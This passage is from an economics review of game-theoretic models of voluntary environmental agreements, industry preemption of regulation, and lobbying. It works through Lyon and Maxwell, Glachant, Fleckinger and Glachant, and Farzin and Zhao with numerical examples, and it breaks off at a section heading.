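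A threat may also be less effective if the regulator negotiates with several firms at once. Manzini and Mariotti (2003), in *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, find that the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome. If so, a threat that alarms most of an industry may achieve little until it also alarms the most stubborn firm.

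### Effort that disappears and comes back

Lyon and Maxwell's challenge is more basic, because it arises even when the industry acts as one. In their game, keeping the advocacy group from campaigning takes an effort of M − k/ρ and costs the industry the square of that amount, while facing a campaign costs it ρM² on average. Preemption is therefore worthwhile only if

(M − k/ρ)² < ρM²

The alternative to effort here is waiting. Although Lyon and Maxwell describe the industry as opposed to the law, it can't spend money in this version to make the law less likely. (They report that an earlier version, in which lobbying by both sides determined ρ, gave similar results.)

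Suppose that M is 0.5 and that organising a campaign costs the group 0.02.

| Passage probability (ρ) | Effort needed for preemption | Cost of that effort | Expected cost of waiting | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing, and no campaign starts |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.013 | preempts |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.025 | waits and risks the bill |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.212 | 0.125 | waits and risks the bill |
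| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.228 | 0.225 | waits and risks the bill |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.229 | 0.238 | preempts |

There is a blockade when ρ is 0.04 or less. Between 0.04 and about 0.052, the industry preempts, and its effort is about 0.11 at the top of that range. Between about 0.052 and about 0.914, it makes no effort. Above about 0.914, it preempts again, with an effort close to 0.48.

The reason is the term k/ρ, which is the average amount the group would spend on organising for each law it won. It is also how far below the law's standard the industry can set its own when it preempts. When ρ is 0.05, the group would have to campaign twenty times to expect one success, so this gap is 0.4 and the industry can preempt by doing much less than the law would require. When ρ is 0.5, the gap is only 0.04, so the industry would have to do nearly everything the law requires to preempt a bill that fails half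 the time. When ρ is close to 1, the gap is even smaller, but the industry is unlikely to escape the law by waiting.

A slightly stronger threat can thus reduce total restraint, not just voluntary restraint. When ρ passes 0.052, the public loses a guaranteed restraint of 0.11 and gets a small chance of 0.5 if the law passes, which averages 0.026. The average doesn't return to 0.11 until ρ is about 0.23, and it keeps rising through the middle range as the law becomes more likely to pass. When the law has an even chance of passing, average restraint is 0.25, although the industry volunteers nothing.

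Lyon and Maxwell show that the gap narrows as the organising cost, k, rises, because a higher k makes preemption cheaper without changing the cost of waiting. If k is 0.05, the industry stops making an effort only when ρ is between about 0.17 and 0.75. If k is 0.074 or more, there is no gap, and the industry preempts at every ρ above the blockade. So the gap appears only when the group can organise cheaply relative to what the law would give it. The gap resembles the collapse of effort in Maxwell and colleagues' model, but it arises without a lobbying contest.

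The result does not depend much on the exact cost function. If costs rose with the cube of effort instead of the square, the gap for a k of 0.02 would still run from about 0.07 to 0.87. Costs that rise more steeply favour preemption, because they make the full standard more expensive relative to a partial one, but they would have to rise very steeply to close a gap that wide.

Lyon and Maxwell think the low end of the range might explain why a growing number of American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in 2004, although the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. Twenty-eight large companies had formed the Chicago Climate Exchange and committed themselves to a 4 per cent cut by 2006. That small commitment fits the model, in which companies make only a little effort when a law is unlikely. But the companies could have had other motives that Lyon and Maxwell deliberately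 leave out of their model, such as influencing the design of later rules or putting rivals at a disadvantage.

They also suggest that the pattern might appear over time. As an issue matures, ρ rises, so an industry might make some effort early, then do nothing more for a while, then make a second, larger effort shortly before a law. This is harder to reconcile with their assumptions, because the model has one round and effort is irreversible. An industry that expected ρ to rise would know that its early effort of 0.1 would not keep the group away for long, so it would have less reason to make that effort. The explanation works better for an industry that looks only a short way ahead or expects the issue to fade.

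### A stricter law instead of a likelier one

Lyon and Maxwell keep M fixed at 0.5. Rearranging their condition, a step they don't take themselves, shows what happens if the standard varies. The industry preempts only while

M < k/(ρ(1 − √ρ))

Suppose k is 0.05 and a bill has an even chance of passing. If M is 0.1 or less, the group has too little to gain from a campaign, and the industry does nothing. As M rises from 0.1 to about 0.34, voluntary effort rises from zero to 0.24. If M is any higher, voluntary effort drops to zero and the industry accepts the risk that a bill passes. Average restraint falls from 0.24 to 0.17 at that point, and returns to 0.24 only when M reaches about 0.48.

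The discount explains this too, because it stays at k/ρ, or 0.1 in this example, however strict the law is. That is half of a standard of 0.2 but only an eighth of a standard of 0.8. The chance that the bill fails, by contrast, halves the industry's expected costs at any standard. So the industry does better by preempting than by waiting if the law is mild, but not if it is severe.

The limits depend heavily on ρ:

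| Passage probability (ρ) | No campaign starts if M is at most | The industry preempts if M is above that and below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 1.08 |

An industry facing a standard of 0.6 would make no effort if the bill had an even chance of passing, but would make an effort of about 0.54 if the chance were nine in ten. A stricter law can end voluntary effort, but making the law nearly certain to pass can restore it. Advocates who want a stronger threat need to distinguish between making the law stricter and making it more likely to pass.

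Making a threat stronger may make it less credible, because stricter bills are often harder to pass. Fleckinger and Glachant note that Lyon and Maxwell assumed this in another of their models, since a strict law provokes more resistance. Suppose that doubling M from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers ρ from 0.9 to 0.5. With a k of 0.05, voluntary effort falls from 0.24 to zero, but average restraint rises to 0.3 because the law requires so much when it does pass. The stricter bill is a failure if only voluntary effort counts, but someone who can tolerate the risk of getting nothing might prefer it.

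The effect of a stricter standard also depends on why legislators want it. If they ask for more because the harm has turned out to be worse, campaigners probably value restraint more too, so the same organising cost deters them less. In Lyon and Maxwell's set-up, doubling the value of each unit of restraint doubles the standard the regulator would choose and halves the discount the industry gets for acting first. Both changes make preemption harder, so the industry is more likely to risk the bill passing when the harm is greater.

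### Restraint with and without a promise

In both models, the industry will accept effort up to M√ρ, a limit that rises steadily with ρ. The models give different results because they differ in what the industry gets in return for that effort.

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the regulator agrees not to impose the law in exchange for the agreement. In Lyon and Maxwell's, nobody promises anything, so the group benefits from whatever restraint the industry has already adopted and can still campaign for the rest. Fleckinger and Glachant see this as the key difference between a voluntary agreement and self-regulation.

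The earlier example, with a standard of 0.5, even odds and a k of 0.02, shows how a promise not to campaign can make a deal possible. A campaign would bring the group 0.25 on average, or 0.23 after expenses, so a group that could bind itself not to campaign would accept any restraint above 0.23. The industry would offer up to 0.35, so a deal between those two levels would leave both better off. Without the promise, the industry would have to restrain itself until the group had too little left to gain from a campaign, which takes 0.46. That is above the industry's limit of 0.35, so it makes no effort and the group has to campaign.

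A stronger threat should therefore bring more restraint when somebody can negotiate on behalf of those who want the law and can keep the bargain afterwards. The policy advice is best supported in this case. The OECD seems to have such arrangements in mind, since its recommendation refers to targets that firms might miss. Lyon and Maxwell's objection applies to restraint that firms adopt by themselves, and to agreements with a regulator who can't stop legislators or campaigners from demanding more later. Such agreements may be worth little to an industry if the legislature is free to ignore them.

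### When firms don't know what a campaign would cost

So far the industry has known exactly how much effort would keep the group away. In practice it has to guess, because it can't see the group's finances or know how easily the group could recruit supporters. Lyon and Maxwell model this by letting the organising cost be K − 0.05, K or K + 0.05. They then make the two outer values more likely while keeping the average the same, which makes the industry less sure of the cost.

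The industry can now choose among three levels of effort. The highest deters the group whatever its cost turns out to be. The other two save money, but the middle level deters the group only if its cost is middling or high, and the lowest only if its cost is high. Any effort between these levels is wasted, because it deters the group in no more cases than the level below.

In the first set of simulations, K is 0.17 and ρ is 0.9. The industry makes an effort of about 0.31 both when it is almost sure that the group's cost is K and when the chance of K is 66 per cent. When all three possible costs are about equally likely, it raises its effort to 0.37, which is enough to deter even the group with the lowest cost. It does so because it has about a one in three chance of facing such a group, and the bill would very probably pass.

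The second set differs only in that K is 0.05, and the effect is reversed. The industry starts with an effort of about 0.44 and, when the three values are about equally likely, cuts it to 0.39. The cheapest campaign now costs the group nothing, so the industry could deter it only by adopting the law's full standard. Deterring the middling group is expensive too. With a better chance that organising costs are high, the industry settles for deterring only that kind of group. (Lyon and Maxwell report starting efforts of 0.32 and 0.45, apparently because their charts move in steps of 0.01.)

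They conclude that uncertainty is more likely to increase effort when campaigns are expensive. Two comparisons are thin support for a general rule, and the second is a rather special case because it includes a group that can campaign for free. The industry's choice in that case is also close, since deterring only the high-cost group costs it about 0.210 on average, against 0.213 for deterring the middling group as well.

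Lyon and Maxwell conclude from these results that a group that seems unlikely to act should keep the industry uncertain about its plans, while a group that seems likely to act should be predictable. They suggest that an organisation with many causes, such as the Sierra Club, might do well to claim that it cares about all of them equally, because it lacks the resources to campaign on most of them. A group with a narrower focus, such as the National Audubon Society, would prefer to make its intentions clear.

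The first half of this advice has better support than the second. In the simulations with expensive campaigns, uncertainty gets the group about 0.06 more restraint without a campaign. In those with cheap campaigns, voluntary effort falls by a similar amount, but the group often campaigns and usually wins, so average restraint rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46. After paying for its campaigns, the group is worse off by less than 0.01. On these numbers, a group that doesn't know which case it is in would have more to gain than to lose from being hard to read.

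*Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that governments that want firms to develop cleaner technology do best, in some contexts, to regulate with some probability but not with certainty. Such a threat is credible in the sense that the government would be willing to carry it out, even though firms can't be sure that it will, so a threat can be credible when ρ is low. In Lyon and Maxwell's game, the advocacy group's threat is credible as long as a campaign would be worth its cost. A threat can be credible in either sense without the law being likely to pass, so advice to make a threat "strong and credible" leaves open how likely the law should be.

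## The view that lobbying power makes agreements possible

In Lyon and Maxwell's calculations the industry can't lobby, and in Segerson and Miceli's model the firm accepts an agreement because a law may or may not pass. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, replaces that uncertainty with lobbying. The legislature is certain to pass a law, but the firm can pay to have it weakened. Glachant, an economist at the École des Mines in Paris, argues that the firm's power to weaken the law gives it and the regulator something to negotiate about. If nobody could sway the legislators, they would pass the standard that was best for society, and a regulator with the same goal would have no reason to settle for an agreement.

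### Paying for a weaker law

The regulator and the firm first try to agree on a target, V. If they fail, the regulator asks the legislature for a law. The firm then offers a campaign contribution to the legislator who writes the bill, and the size of the contribution depends on the standard, M, that the legislator adopts. Both campaign money and satisfied voters help the legislator to win re-election, so the legislator maximises

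w × W(M) + (1 − w) × x

Here W(M) is social welfare under the standard M, x is the contribution, and w is the weight the legislator puts on welfare, between 0 and 1. Each unit of restraint is worth 1 to society and costs the firm more than the unit before it, so welfare is M − C(M), where C(M) is the firm's total cost. Welfare is highest when the last unit of restraint costs exactly 1.

The legislator can always refuse the money and pass the best standard. The firm therefore has to make up for the welfare that a weaker law would sacrifice, and the smallest contribution that does so is

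x = w/(1 − w) × [W(best standard) − W(M)]

The firm picks the M that minimises the sum of this contribution and the cost of complying. One more unit of restraint raises the cost of complying by C′(M) and reduces the contribution by w/(1 − w) × (1 − C′(M)). These amounts are equal when C′(M) = w. The law therefore requires restraint only up to the point where the last unit costs the firm w, when it should require restraint until the last unit costs 1.

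Suppose restraint of M costs the firm M²/2 and w is 0.25. The best standard is 1, but with lobbying the law requires only 0.25. The firm spends about 0.031 on complying and 0.094 on the contribution, or 0.125 in all. Without lobbying, it would have to meet the best standard, which would cost 0.5.

With an agreement, the firm avoids both the contribution and the law. It will accept any target that costs it 0.125 or less, that is, any target up to 0.5, which is twice what the law would require. The regulator will accept anything above 0.25, so the two can agree on any target between 0.25 and 0.5.

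Glachant proves that a binding agreement always exists. The regulator will accept no standard weaker than the one the law would set. If the agreement sets that same standard, the firm saves its lobbying contribution, so it would accept a somewhat stricter standard before preferring the law. This holds even when lobbying has hardly any effect, as long as the contribution is above zero. But the agreement always falls short of the best standard, because the firm lobbies only if doing so leaves it better off than meeting the best standard would.

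| Weight on welfare (w) | Standard in the law | Contribution | Agreement with equal bargaining power | Strictest agreement the firm will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.115 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.077 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A low w means that lobbying is cheap. It acts like a low blocking cost (b), except that the firm's money lowers the standard and not the law's chance of passing. As lobbying gets cheaper (moving up the table), the law and the agreement both get weaker, but the law weakens faster, so the agreement's advantage over the law grows. A regulator would still rather face the firm in the bottom row, where an agreement adds little, than the one in the top row, where it multiplies restraint several times.

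In the draft, Glachant concludes that the agreement's advantage over the law always grows as the legislature becomes more responsive to lobbying. In this example, though, the welfare gain grows only until w falls to about 0.13. Below that, the law is so weak that the firm won't concede much to avoid it.

The result that agreements do better than laws also depends on who negotiates and who lobbies. Glachant's regulator cares only about welfare, so it never signs an agreement that lowers it. Hansen (1997) warns that agreements may reduce welfare, and in a later version of that work, as Glachant describes it, the regulator is biased and the legislature is not. Suppose a regulator counts the firm's costs double. It would sign an agreement for restraint of 0.5 although the legislature would have required 1, and welfare would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. According to Hansen, a legislative veto over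 agreements reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

The legislator's control of the bill matters too. Glachant notes that if the regulator wrote the bill and the legislator could only accept or reject it, the regulator would propose the best standard and the legislator would pass it, whatever the firm offered. The assumption that only the firm lobbies seems to matter less. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) models a green group and a polluters' group competing for influence over the legislature, and an agreement that improves on the law still always emerges.

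### When the firm can break its word

So far the agreement has been binding, but almost no real agreement is. Glachant knew of only a few exceptions, in the Netherlands and Belgium. If a firm breaks a non-binding agreement, all the regulator can do is go to the legislature at that point, and the law then arrives later than it would have done without the agreement. The firm gives less weight to later costs. If it counts each dollar of later cost as δ dollars today, where δ (the *discount factor*) is between 0 and 1, it keeps the agreement only when

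C(V) ≤ δ × [C(M) + x]

In the example with w at 0.25, the law and the lobbying together cost the firm 0.125. If δ is 0.16, avoiding that cost later is worth only 0.02 to the firm today, so it will keep an agreement of up to 0.2 and break anything stricter. That is less than the 0.25 the law would require, so the regulator should legislate at once.

A discount factor of 0.16 is low. A firm that discounts the future at 20 per cent a year would have a factor that low only if it expected the law to take ten years. With a rate of 10 per cent and a delay of five years, δ is about 0.62 and the firm will keep an agreement of up to 0.39. Doubt about whether the law will ever come lowers the effective discount factor, just as impatience does. If the second firm thinks there is only a one in four chance that the regulator will follow through, its effective discount factor falls to about 0.16.

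With this cost function, the strictest agreement the firm will keep is √(δw), and the law would require w, so the agreement can be stricter than the law only if δ is greater than w. Even a fairly impatient firm may keep such an agreement if legislators are easily lobbied, but only a very patient firm will keep one if legislators care mostly about welfare.

The published version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant 2007), also finds that such agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. The 2004 draft is inconsistent on the first condition. In the abstract, Glachant favours agreements with patient firms where legislators respond little to lobbying, but according to a proposition in the body, agreements emerge more easily where legislators respond a lot.

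Lobbying can still be too effective for an agreement to be worthwhile. If δ is 0.5, a credible agreement yields no more welfare than the law when w is 0.5. Its advantage rises to about 0.10 as w falls to about 0.09, then shrinks towards zero as w falls further. A weak law makes an agreement attractive to the regulator, but that law is also the only punishment if the firm breaks the agreement, so neither side benefits when the firm controls the legislature completely.

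A firm that can break an agreement may also sign one it does not intend to keep. In the example with a δ of 0.16, an immediate law would cost the firm 0.125, while signing an agreement, ignoring it and facing the law later would cost the equivalent of 0.02. The firm will therefore sign any target, however strict. This makes an ambitious promise about pollution or AI safety weak evidence that the firm means to keep it.

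A regulator who doesn't know how patient the firm is has to weigh a stricter target against a higher risk that the firm will break the agreement. Suppose w is 0.25 again. If the regulator knows that δ is 0.5, it can reliably get 0.35, which is better than the law. If it knows only that δ is between 0.1 and 0.9, with every value equally likely, its best target is about 0.26, and there is a 21 per cent chance that the firm won't meet it. Expected welfare is then 0.178, compared with 0.219 from legislating immediately. The firm's average patience is the same in both cases, so the uncertainty alone makes the law the better choice.

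That calculation follows the draft in treating a broken agreement as worth nothing to society, even though a law follows it. If the regulator gave the later law its full value, the same target would give expected welfare of about 0.225, slightly more than an immediate law would. This is presumably why the regulator's own patience appears in the published conclusion.

Glachant expects agreements to be common in heavy industry and energy, where companies are large and lobby well, but also writes in the same passage of the draft that these firms discount the future heavily because their investments are large and hard to reverse. According to the published finding, strong lobbying favours an agreement and heavy discounting counts against it, so the prediction for these industries is less clear than it looks.

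The model may also overstate how much the firm fears punishment. A regulator who preferred an agreement to a weak law the first time has the same reason to prefer a new agreement after the firm has broken the old one. A firm that expects another negotiation loses less by breaking the agreement. Glachant assumes that the regulator goes straight to the legislature instead. That assumption would be reasonable for a regulator with a reputation to protect with other industries, but less so for one that deals with a single industry and badly needs its cooperation.

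### A regulator who doesn't wait for campaigners

Glachant objects that the blockade in Maxwell and colleagues' model works only if no regulator can start the legislative process. A regulator with that power would use it if firms did nothing, so the firms would again have a reason to restrain themselves.

The objection is right about countries and industries where a regulator has both the authority and the wish to bring a bill forward, as environmental ministries often do. But in Glachant's model the regulator gives up nothing to start a law, and the blockade can return if it has to give something up. With w at 0.25, the law is worth 0.219 to society. The regulator takes over the burden of organising from citizens, but it would leave the firm alone if it had to give up more than that in staff time or in other bills it could have promoted.

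An active regulator could also help at the other extreme, where k is so low that firms give up on preemption and fight. In the earlier example with cheap restraint and a k of 0.2, preemption failed because the firm had to offer restraint of 1.52 to keep the group out but would offer at most 1.49. If a regulator acted for the group and could promise that no law would follow, restraint of 0.6 would leave the group as well off as a fight, and any agreement between 0.6 and 1.49 would suit both sides. But a regulator can seldom make that promise on behalf of independent campaigners.

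However, giving the regulator more freedom doesn't always lead firms to do more voluntarily. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Maxwell, 2016) models a regulator that can be flexible with firms that would find a rule expensive to comply with. A firm that could comply cheaply makes a law less likely if it does a lot voluntarily, but it also reveals that its costs are low. If the law passes anyway, the regulator will enforce it strictly against that firm. The firm may therefore do better to hide its low costs by doing little, like the rest of the industry.

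### Early effort before a negotiation

In Glachant's model, the firm waits for the regulator to open negotiations. Fleckinger and Glachant let the firm act first, and they assume that legislation takes effort from the regulator, who has to gather evidence and persuade legislators. As an example of negotiated agreements, they give those between the European Commission and European, Japanese and Korean carmakers on carbon dioxide from new cars. A carmaker that expected such talks could have cut emissions beforehand, and the question is whether the public would have benefited.

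Early effort affects the firm's bargaining position in two opposite ways. It improves the firm's prospects without an agreement by making a law less likely, as the earlier illustration of the model showed. But it also worsens those prospects, because the firm cannot undo its early effort even if no law passes.

Which effect matters more depends on bargaining power. A weak regulator gets only the minimum it would accept. Early effort would raise that minimum, because the regulator could then be sure of some restraint even if the law failed, so the firm makes no early effort. A strong regulator gets the most the firm will accept, and the firm can lower that maximum by acting early. Fleckinger and Glachant prove that there is a single threshold of regulator bargaining power above which the firm makes an early effort and below which it doesn't.

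The earlier example, in which the best level of restraint is worth 1 to society and costs the firm 1, shows roughly how large the harm is.

| Who has the bargaining power | Agreement if the firm can't act early | Early effort | Agreement after that effort | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Both equally | 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Regulator | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

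The early effort does almost no damage when bargaining power is equal, but when the regulator is strong it reduces the agreement from 0.71 to 0.55 and society's net benefit from 0.91 to 0.80.

If the regulator can't sign agreements, the firm's early effort instead leaves society better off. The firm again makes an effort of 0.36, this time to reduce the chance of a law from 50 to 21 per cent, and society's net benefit after the regulator's expenses rises from 0.25 to 0.63. Society gains because it keeps the 0.36 if the law fails, and because the regulator spends less on getting the law passed. The regulator could have spent as much as before, so it cuts back only because that is worthwhile.

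Fleckinger and Glachant therefore ask whether governments should forbid agreements, since they can hardly forbid firms to clean up. The answer again depends on bargaining power: a ban would raise society's net benefit from 0.25 to 0.63 in the first row of the table, but lower it from 0.80 to 0.63 in the last. The ban would have to be in place before the firm acts, because afterwards both the regulator and the firm gain from signing an agreement. A ban is most needed when the regulator is weak, but a weak regulator may also be the least able to resist a firm that asks for talks.

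These conclusions depend on the order of events. In Lyon and Maxwell's paper on taxation and public voluntary agreements, the regulator first tries to pass a tax and offers an agreement, with a subsidy, only if the tax fails. In that model, early effort by firms is good for society. Fleckinger and Glachant think the order in their own model fits Europe and Japan better, because firms there usually make agreements to avoid a law.

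The conclusions also depend on what the regulator's work achieves. If that work makes the law stricter instead of more likely to pass, early effort no longer affects welfare. When agreements are possible, the firm gains nothing from early effort, because it can do at least as well by negotiating. When they aren't, the firm does just enough to make the regulator drop the law, which leaves society exactly as well off as the law would have. The claim that early effort is harmful therefore depends on the regulator's work changing ρ, and it doesn't carry over to a threat whose only uncertain feature is M.

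Fleckinger and Glachant find much the same pattern with several firms that can free-ride. When every firm has to sign and the regulator has all the bargaining power, one laggard does less than the others and its position sets the terms for everybody. They conclude that regulators should avoid negotiating with firms that have already coordinated, whereas Maxwell and colleagues advise letting industries coordinate. They argue that coordinated firms would have one member do nothing to get a laxer agreement. This isn't convincing, because the laggard in their model already chooses the effort that makes the agreement as lax as possible, and that effort is above zero. Where no agreement will follow, they too think coordination helps, because it increases early effort and benefits both the regulator and the firms.

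### Adding the firm's lobbying

In the basic version of the model only the regulator can influence the law's chances. Fleckinger and Glachant then let the firm spend money against it. If the regulator spends g and the firm spends l, the law passes with probability g/(g + l), a standard formula for contests of this sort. When both sides have chosen their best level of spending, the probability is

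ρ = society's gain from the law / (society's gain + the firm's loss)

Society's gain and the firm's loss from the law are both measured from the situation after the firm's early effort. In the example, if the firm has done nothing, society would gain 1 and the firm would lose 1, so the law has an even chance of passing and each side spends 0.25. The law had the same chance in the version without lobbying, at the same cost to the regulator. The only difference is that the firm now spends 0.25 on lobbying.

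That change makes the firm more willing to settle. Its expected loss without an agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so it will accept restraint of up to 0.87, compared with 0.71 before. This is Glachant's original point in another form, since the firm pays in restraint for what it saves on politics. It will still act early against a strong regulator. An effort of 0.5 reduces the agreement from 0.87 to 0.76, so early effort continues to harm society when an agreement follows. (The formula for the firm's lobbying in the 2010 working paper actually gives the regulator's spending. These figures use the corrected formula, and the conclusions hold.)

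In this example, if agreements are impossible, a firm also makes more early effort when it can lobby (0.5) than when it can't (0.36). Early effort narrows the gap between the existing situation and the law, which leaves both sides less to fight over and cuts the firm's lobbying spending from 0.25 to 0.14. The result depends on both sides having to keep spending against each other. A firm that could block a law cheaply, without provoking the regulator to spend more, would not have this reason to make an early effort.

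## The view that lobbying displaces voluntary effort

In Glachant's model, the firm's power to weaken a law leads to an agreement, but other economists find that firms with political influence make less voluntary effort. A firm that expects to defeat or delay a law has less reason to prepare for it, and it may even gain by keeping technology that makes the law expensive to obey.

### A tax that industry can defeat

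In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon and Maxwell model a regulator who wants to tax pollution but needs the legislature's approval. A tax that would cost the industry more is less likely to pass, because firms resist it harder. If the tax fails, the regulator can still offer a subsidy to firms that voluntarily adopt a clean technology.

Opposition leads the regulator to propose a tax below the harm that each unit of pollution does, because a lower tax is more likely to pass. Suppose the firm from the earlier tax example, which earns e − e²/2 from emitting e units, does harm of 0.5 with each unit. Without opposition, the best tax would be 0.5, which would cost the firm 0.375. Suppose also that every 0.01 of loss to the firm lowers the chance of passage by two percentage points. A tax of 0.5 then has only a 25 per cent chance of passing, while a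 tax of 0.25 has a 56 per cent chance and still brings three quarters of the benefit. The regulator does best to propose 0.25, half the ideal rate.

The subsidy is weak too. The government has to raise the money through costly taxes, and it pays some firms more than they would have needed to join. A subsidy also keeps inefficient polluters in business, while a tax would drive some of them out. The prospect of a subsidy makes the tax harder to pass, because firms lose the subsidy if the tax passes. If the subsidy were worth 0.05 to the firm in the example, the chance of passing a tax of 0.25 would fall from 56 to 46 per cent.

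Firms in this model have no reason to act early if they are sure to defeat the tax. If they aren't sure, early effort pays only when it is large enough to stop the regulator from proposing the tax. Early effort can also make the tax more likely to pass, because firms that have already adopted the clean technology would lose little from it, so the industry as a whole resists less. Lyon and Maxwell show that preemption is possible if the chance of passage doesn't respond much to the industry's losses and proposing a tax is costly enough, though it may be possible in other cases too.

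Their main example is the American energy tax of 1993. Lobbyists began planning to defeat it in December 1992, a month before Clinton took office and two months before the plan reached Congress. The National Association of Manufacturers helped bring 1,400 lobby groups together as the American Energy Alliance, and paid most of the cost along with the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute. Industries won so many exemptions that little of the original design was left by June, when the White House withdrew the tax.

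That October the administration published a climate plan built on voluntary programmes and subsidies, including $200 million a year for energy-efficient technology. The plan was supposed to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, but it didn't. Johnson & Johnson joined several programmes and received case studies, free software and access to a technical hotline. According to a case study that Lyon and Maxwell cite, this help was the company's chief reason for joining. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told Lyon and Maxwell that the agency typically used such programmes where it had no legal authority to demand more. None described a threat of regulation as important.

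A company's membership in a voluntary programme may therefore mean that a threat has failed rather than worked. But the case doesn't show that the companies would have cut their emissions if they had been unable to lobby. They might have done nothing and paid the tax. The model doesn't resolve this either, because resisting the tax costs its firms nothing, so they never have to choose between spending money on lobbying and spending it on restraint.

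The model suggests one reason why the energy tax met more opposition than the threat of drug price controls. A tax on nearly all energy would have cost many industries money, and those industries could easily agree to oppose it but could hardly have agreed on a common programme of restraint. The drug makers were a single industry and had a simple way to restrain themselves, which was to adopt a common limit on price rises. This is only a partial explanation, since the most exposed drug makers also gave more to politicians.

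### Two kinds of capital

*Pollution Abatement Investment When Firms Lobby Against Environmental Regulation* (Farzin and Zhao, 2003) models lobbying as an investment by a firm that expects a pollution tax to rise. The firm can invest in both abatement capital, which is equipment that reduces the pollution from each unit of output, and lobby capital, which is influence gained through contacts and contributions. Both depreciate, so the firm has to keep spending to maintain either one.

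In the first version of the model, the date of the tax rise is fixed but its size is not, as when a law comes up for renewal. Lobbying lowers the highest rate that legislators might choose. The firm does all its lobbying just before the decision because influence fades. But it invests less in equipment from the beginning, because it knows that it will lobby and that the tax will probably be lower as a result.

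Suppose there is no tax now and the new rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.8, so the average is 0.4. If lobbying lowers the top of the range to 0.6, the average falls to 0.3. Equipment that removes one unit of pollution a year will save the firm an average of 0.3 a year in tax instead of 0.4. If the cost of removing another unit rises in proportion to the amount already removed, the firm will install a quarter less equipment.

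In the model, lobbying displaces clean equipment by making it less valuable. The firm can afford both, so a larger budget would not change its behavior. The effect is stronger when lobbying is more efficient.

In the second version, legislators have fixed the new rate and the firm lobbies to postpone it. Farzin and Zhao give the example of carmakers, who had been rather successful in delaying rules on low-emission cars. Each further delay takes more influence than the one before, so the firm lobbies continuously and spends more and more. It stops when another month of delay would cost more than a month of the lower tax is worth.

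If lobbying becomes more efficient, the tax arrives later and the firm invests less in clean equipment both before and after it arrives. The firm still owns more clean equipment on the day the tax takes effect, because it has had longer to accumulate it. Someone who compared firms on the day each became subject to the tax could therefore conclude that the successful lobbyist had prepared better, even though it would have been the dirtier firm on any given calendar date before then.

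### Uncertain size and uncertain timing

Uncertainty affects lobbying differently in the two versions. When the size of the tax is uncertain, the firm usually lobbies less than it would against a known tax with the same average. As the earlier tax example showed, an uncertain tax costs a firm less than a certain one with the same average, so the firm prefers a wider range of possible rates. Lobbying lowers the average rate but also narrows the range, which offsets part of the firm's gain.

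For the firm in the earlier example, lowering a known tax from 0.4 to 0.3 is worth 0.065. If the tax is uncertain, lowering the top of its range from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the average by the same amount but is worth only 0.053. If the lobbying cost 0.06, the firm would pay for it only if it knew the rate. Farzin and Zhao prove the result only for cases in which the range is narrow or the firm's profits have a fairly simple shape.

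The firm lobbies more when the timing of the tax is uncertain. If it knew how much influence would delay the tax by another month, it would buy only that much. When lobbying only improves the odds of a delay, no amount is exactly enough, so the firm keeps extra influence to protect itself against a sudden end to the low rate. This comparison is rougher than the one for size, because Farzin and Zhao treat a probability of delay in one model as equivalent to a length of delay in the other.

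The results suggest that a government that can't stop firms from lobbying could commit to either a date or a rate. The better choice depends on how much lobbying over each reduces investment in clean equipment. The results on uncertainty seem to favour fixing the date, since an uncertain date encourages lobbying and an uncertain rate discourages it, but a government would also have to consider how uncertainty affects investment directly.

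The model leaves out preemption. The firm's clean equipment prepares it for the tax but doesn't affect whether the tax passes, how high it is or when it begins. Lobbying is the only way to influence policy, so we would expect it to compete with abatement. The model supports the claim that lobbying displaces preparation for a law, but it doesn't establish that lobbying displaces restraint that firms adopt to prevent one. It also leaves out opponents who respond to the firm's spending.

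Farzin and Zhao also assume that the firm always lobbies against the tax. *Environmental Lobbying, Innovation and the Green Transition* (2026) raises the possibility that firms with greener technology lobby for greener rules to increase demand for that technology. In that case, lobbying and clean investment would rise together.

### A tax too high to prepare for

A severe threat can reduce investment even when nobody lobbies. In *Pollution Abatement Investment When Environmental Regulation Is Uncertain*, Farzin and Kort (2000) find that a higher pollution tax encourages investment in clean equipment only up to a threshold. Beyond that, the firm may respond mainly by producing less, which leaves it less pollution to clean up.

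In a simple case, the threshold tax rate is

p(1 − a)/α

where p is the price of the product and α is the pollution from each unit of output. The exponent a measures how easily the firm can change its output: one per cent more labour raises output by a per cent. If a is close to 1, the firm can expand or shrink easily and the threshold is close to zero.

Farzin and Kort illustrate this with a price of 1.5, a wage of 1 and pollution of 0.75 per unit. If a is 0.5, the threshold is 1. At a tax of 0.5, the firm produces 0.56 and pays 0.21 in tax. At a tax of 1, it produces 0.38 and pays 0.28. At a tax of 1.5, it produces 0.19 and again pays 0.21. Equipment that makes output one per cent cleaner saves about one per cent of the tax bill, so it is worth no more at a tax of 1.5 than at a tax of 0.5. In some cases, the tax could even increase pollution.

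Voluntary effort may fall as a threat becomes more severe because the firm plans to sell less of the product or give it up, rather than for political reasons. Farzin and Kort also find that a credible threat to bring the tax forward increases investment if the tax rate is below the threshold. By the same logic, lobbying for delay reduces investment.

### Staying dirty to get a weaker rule

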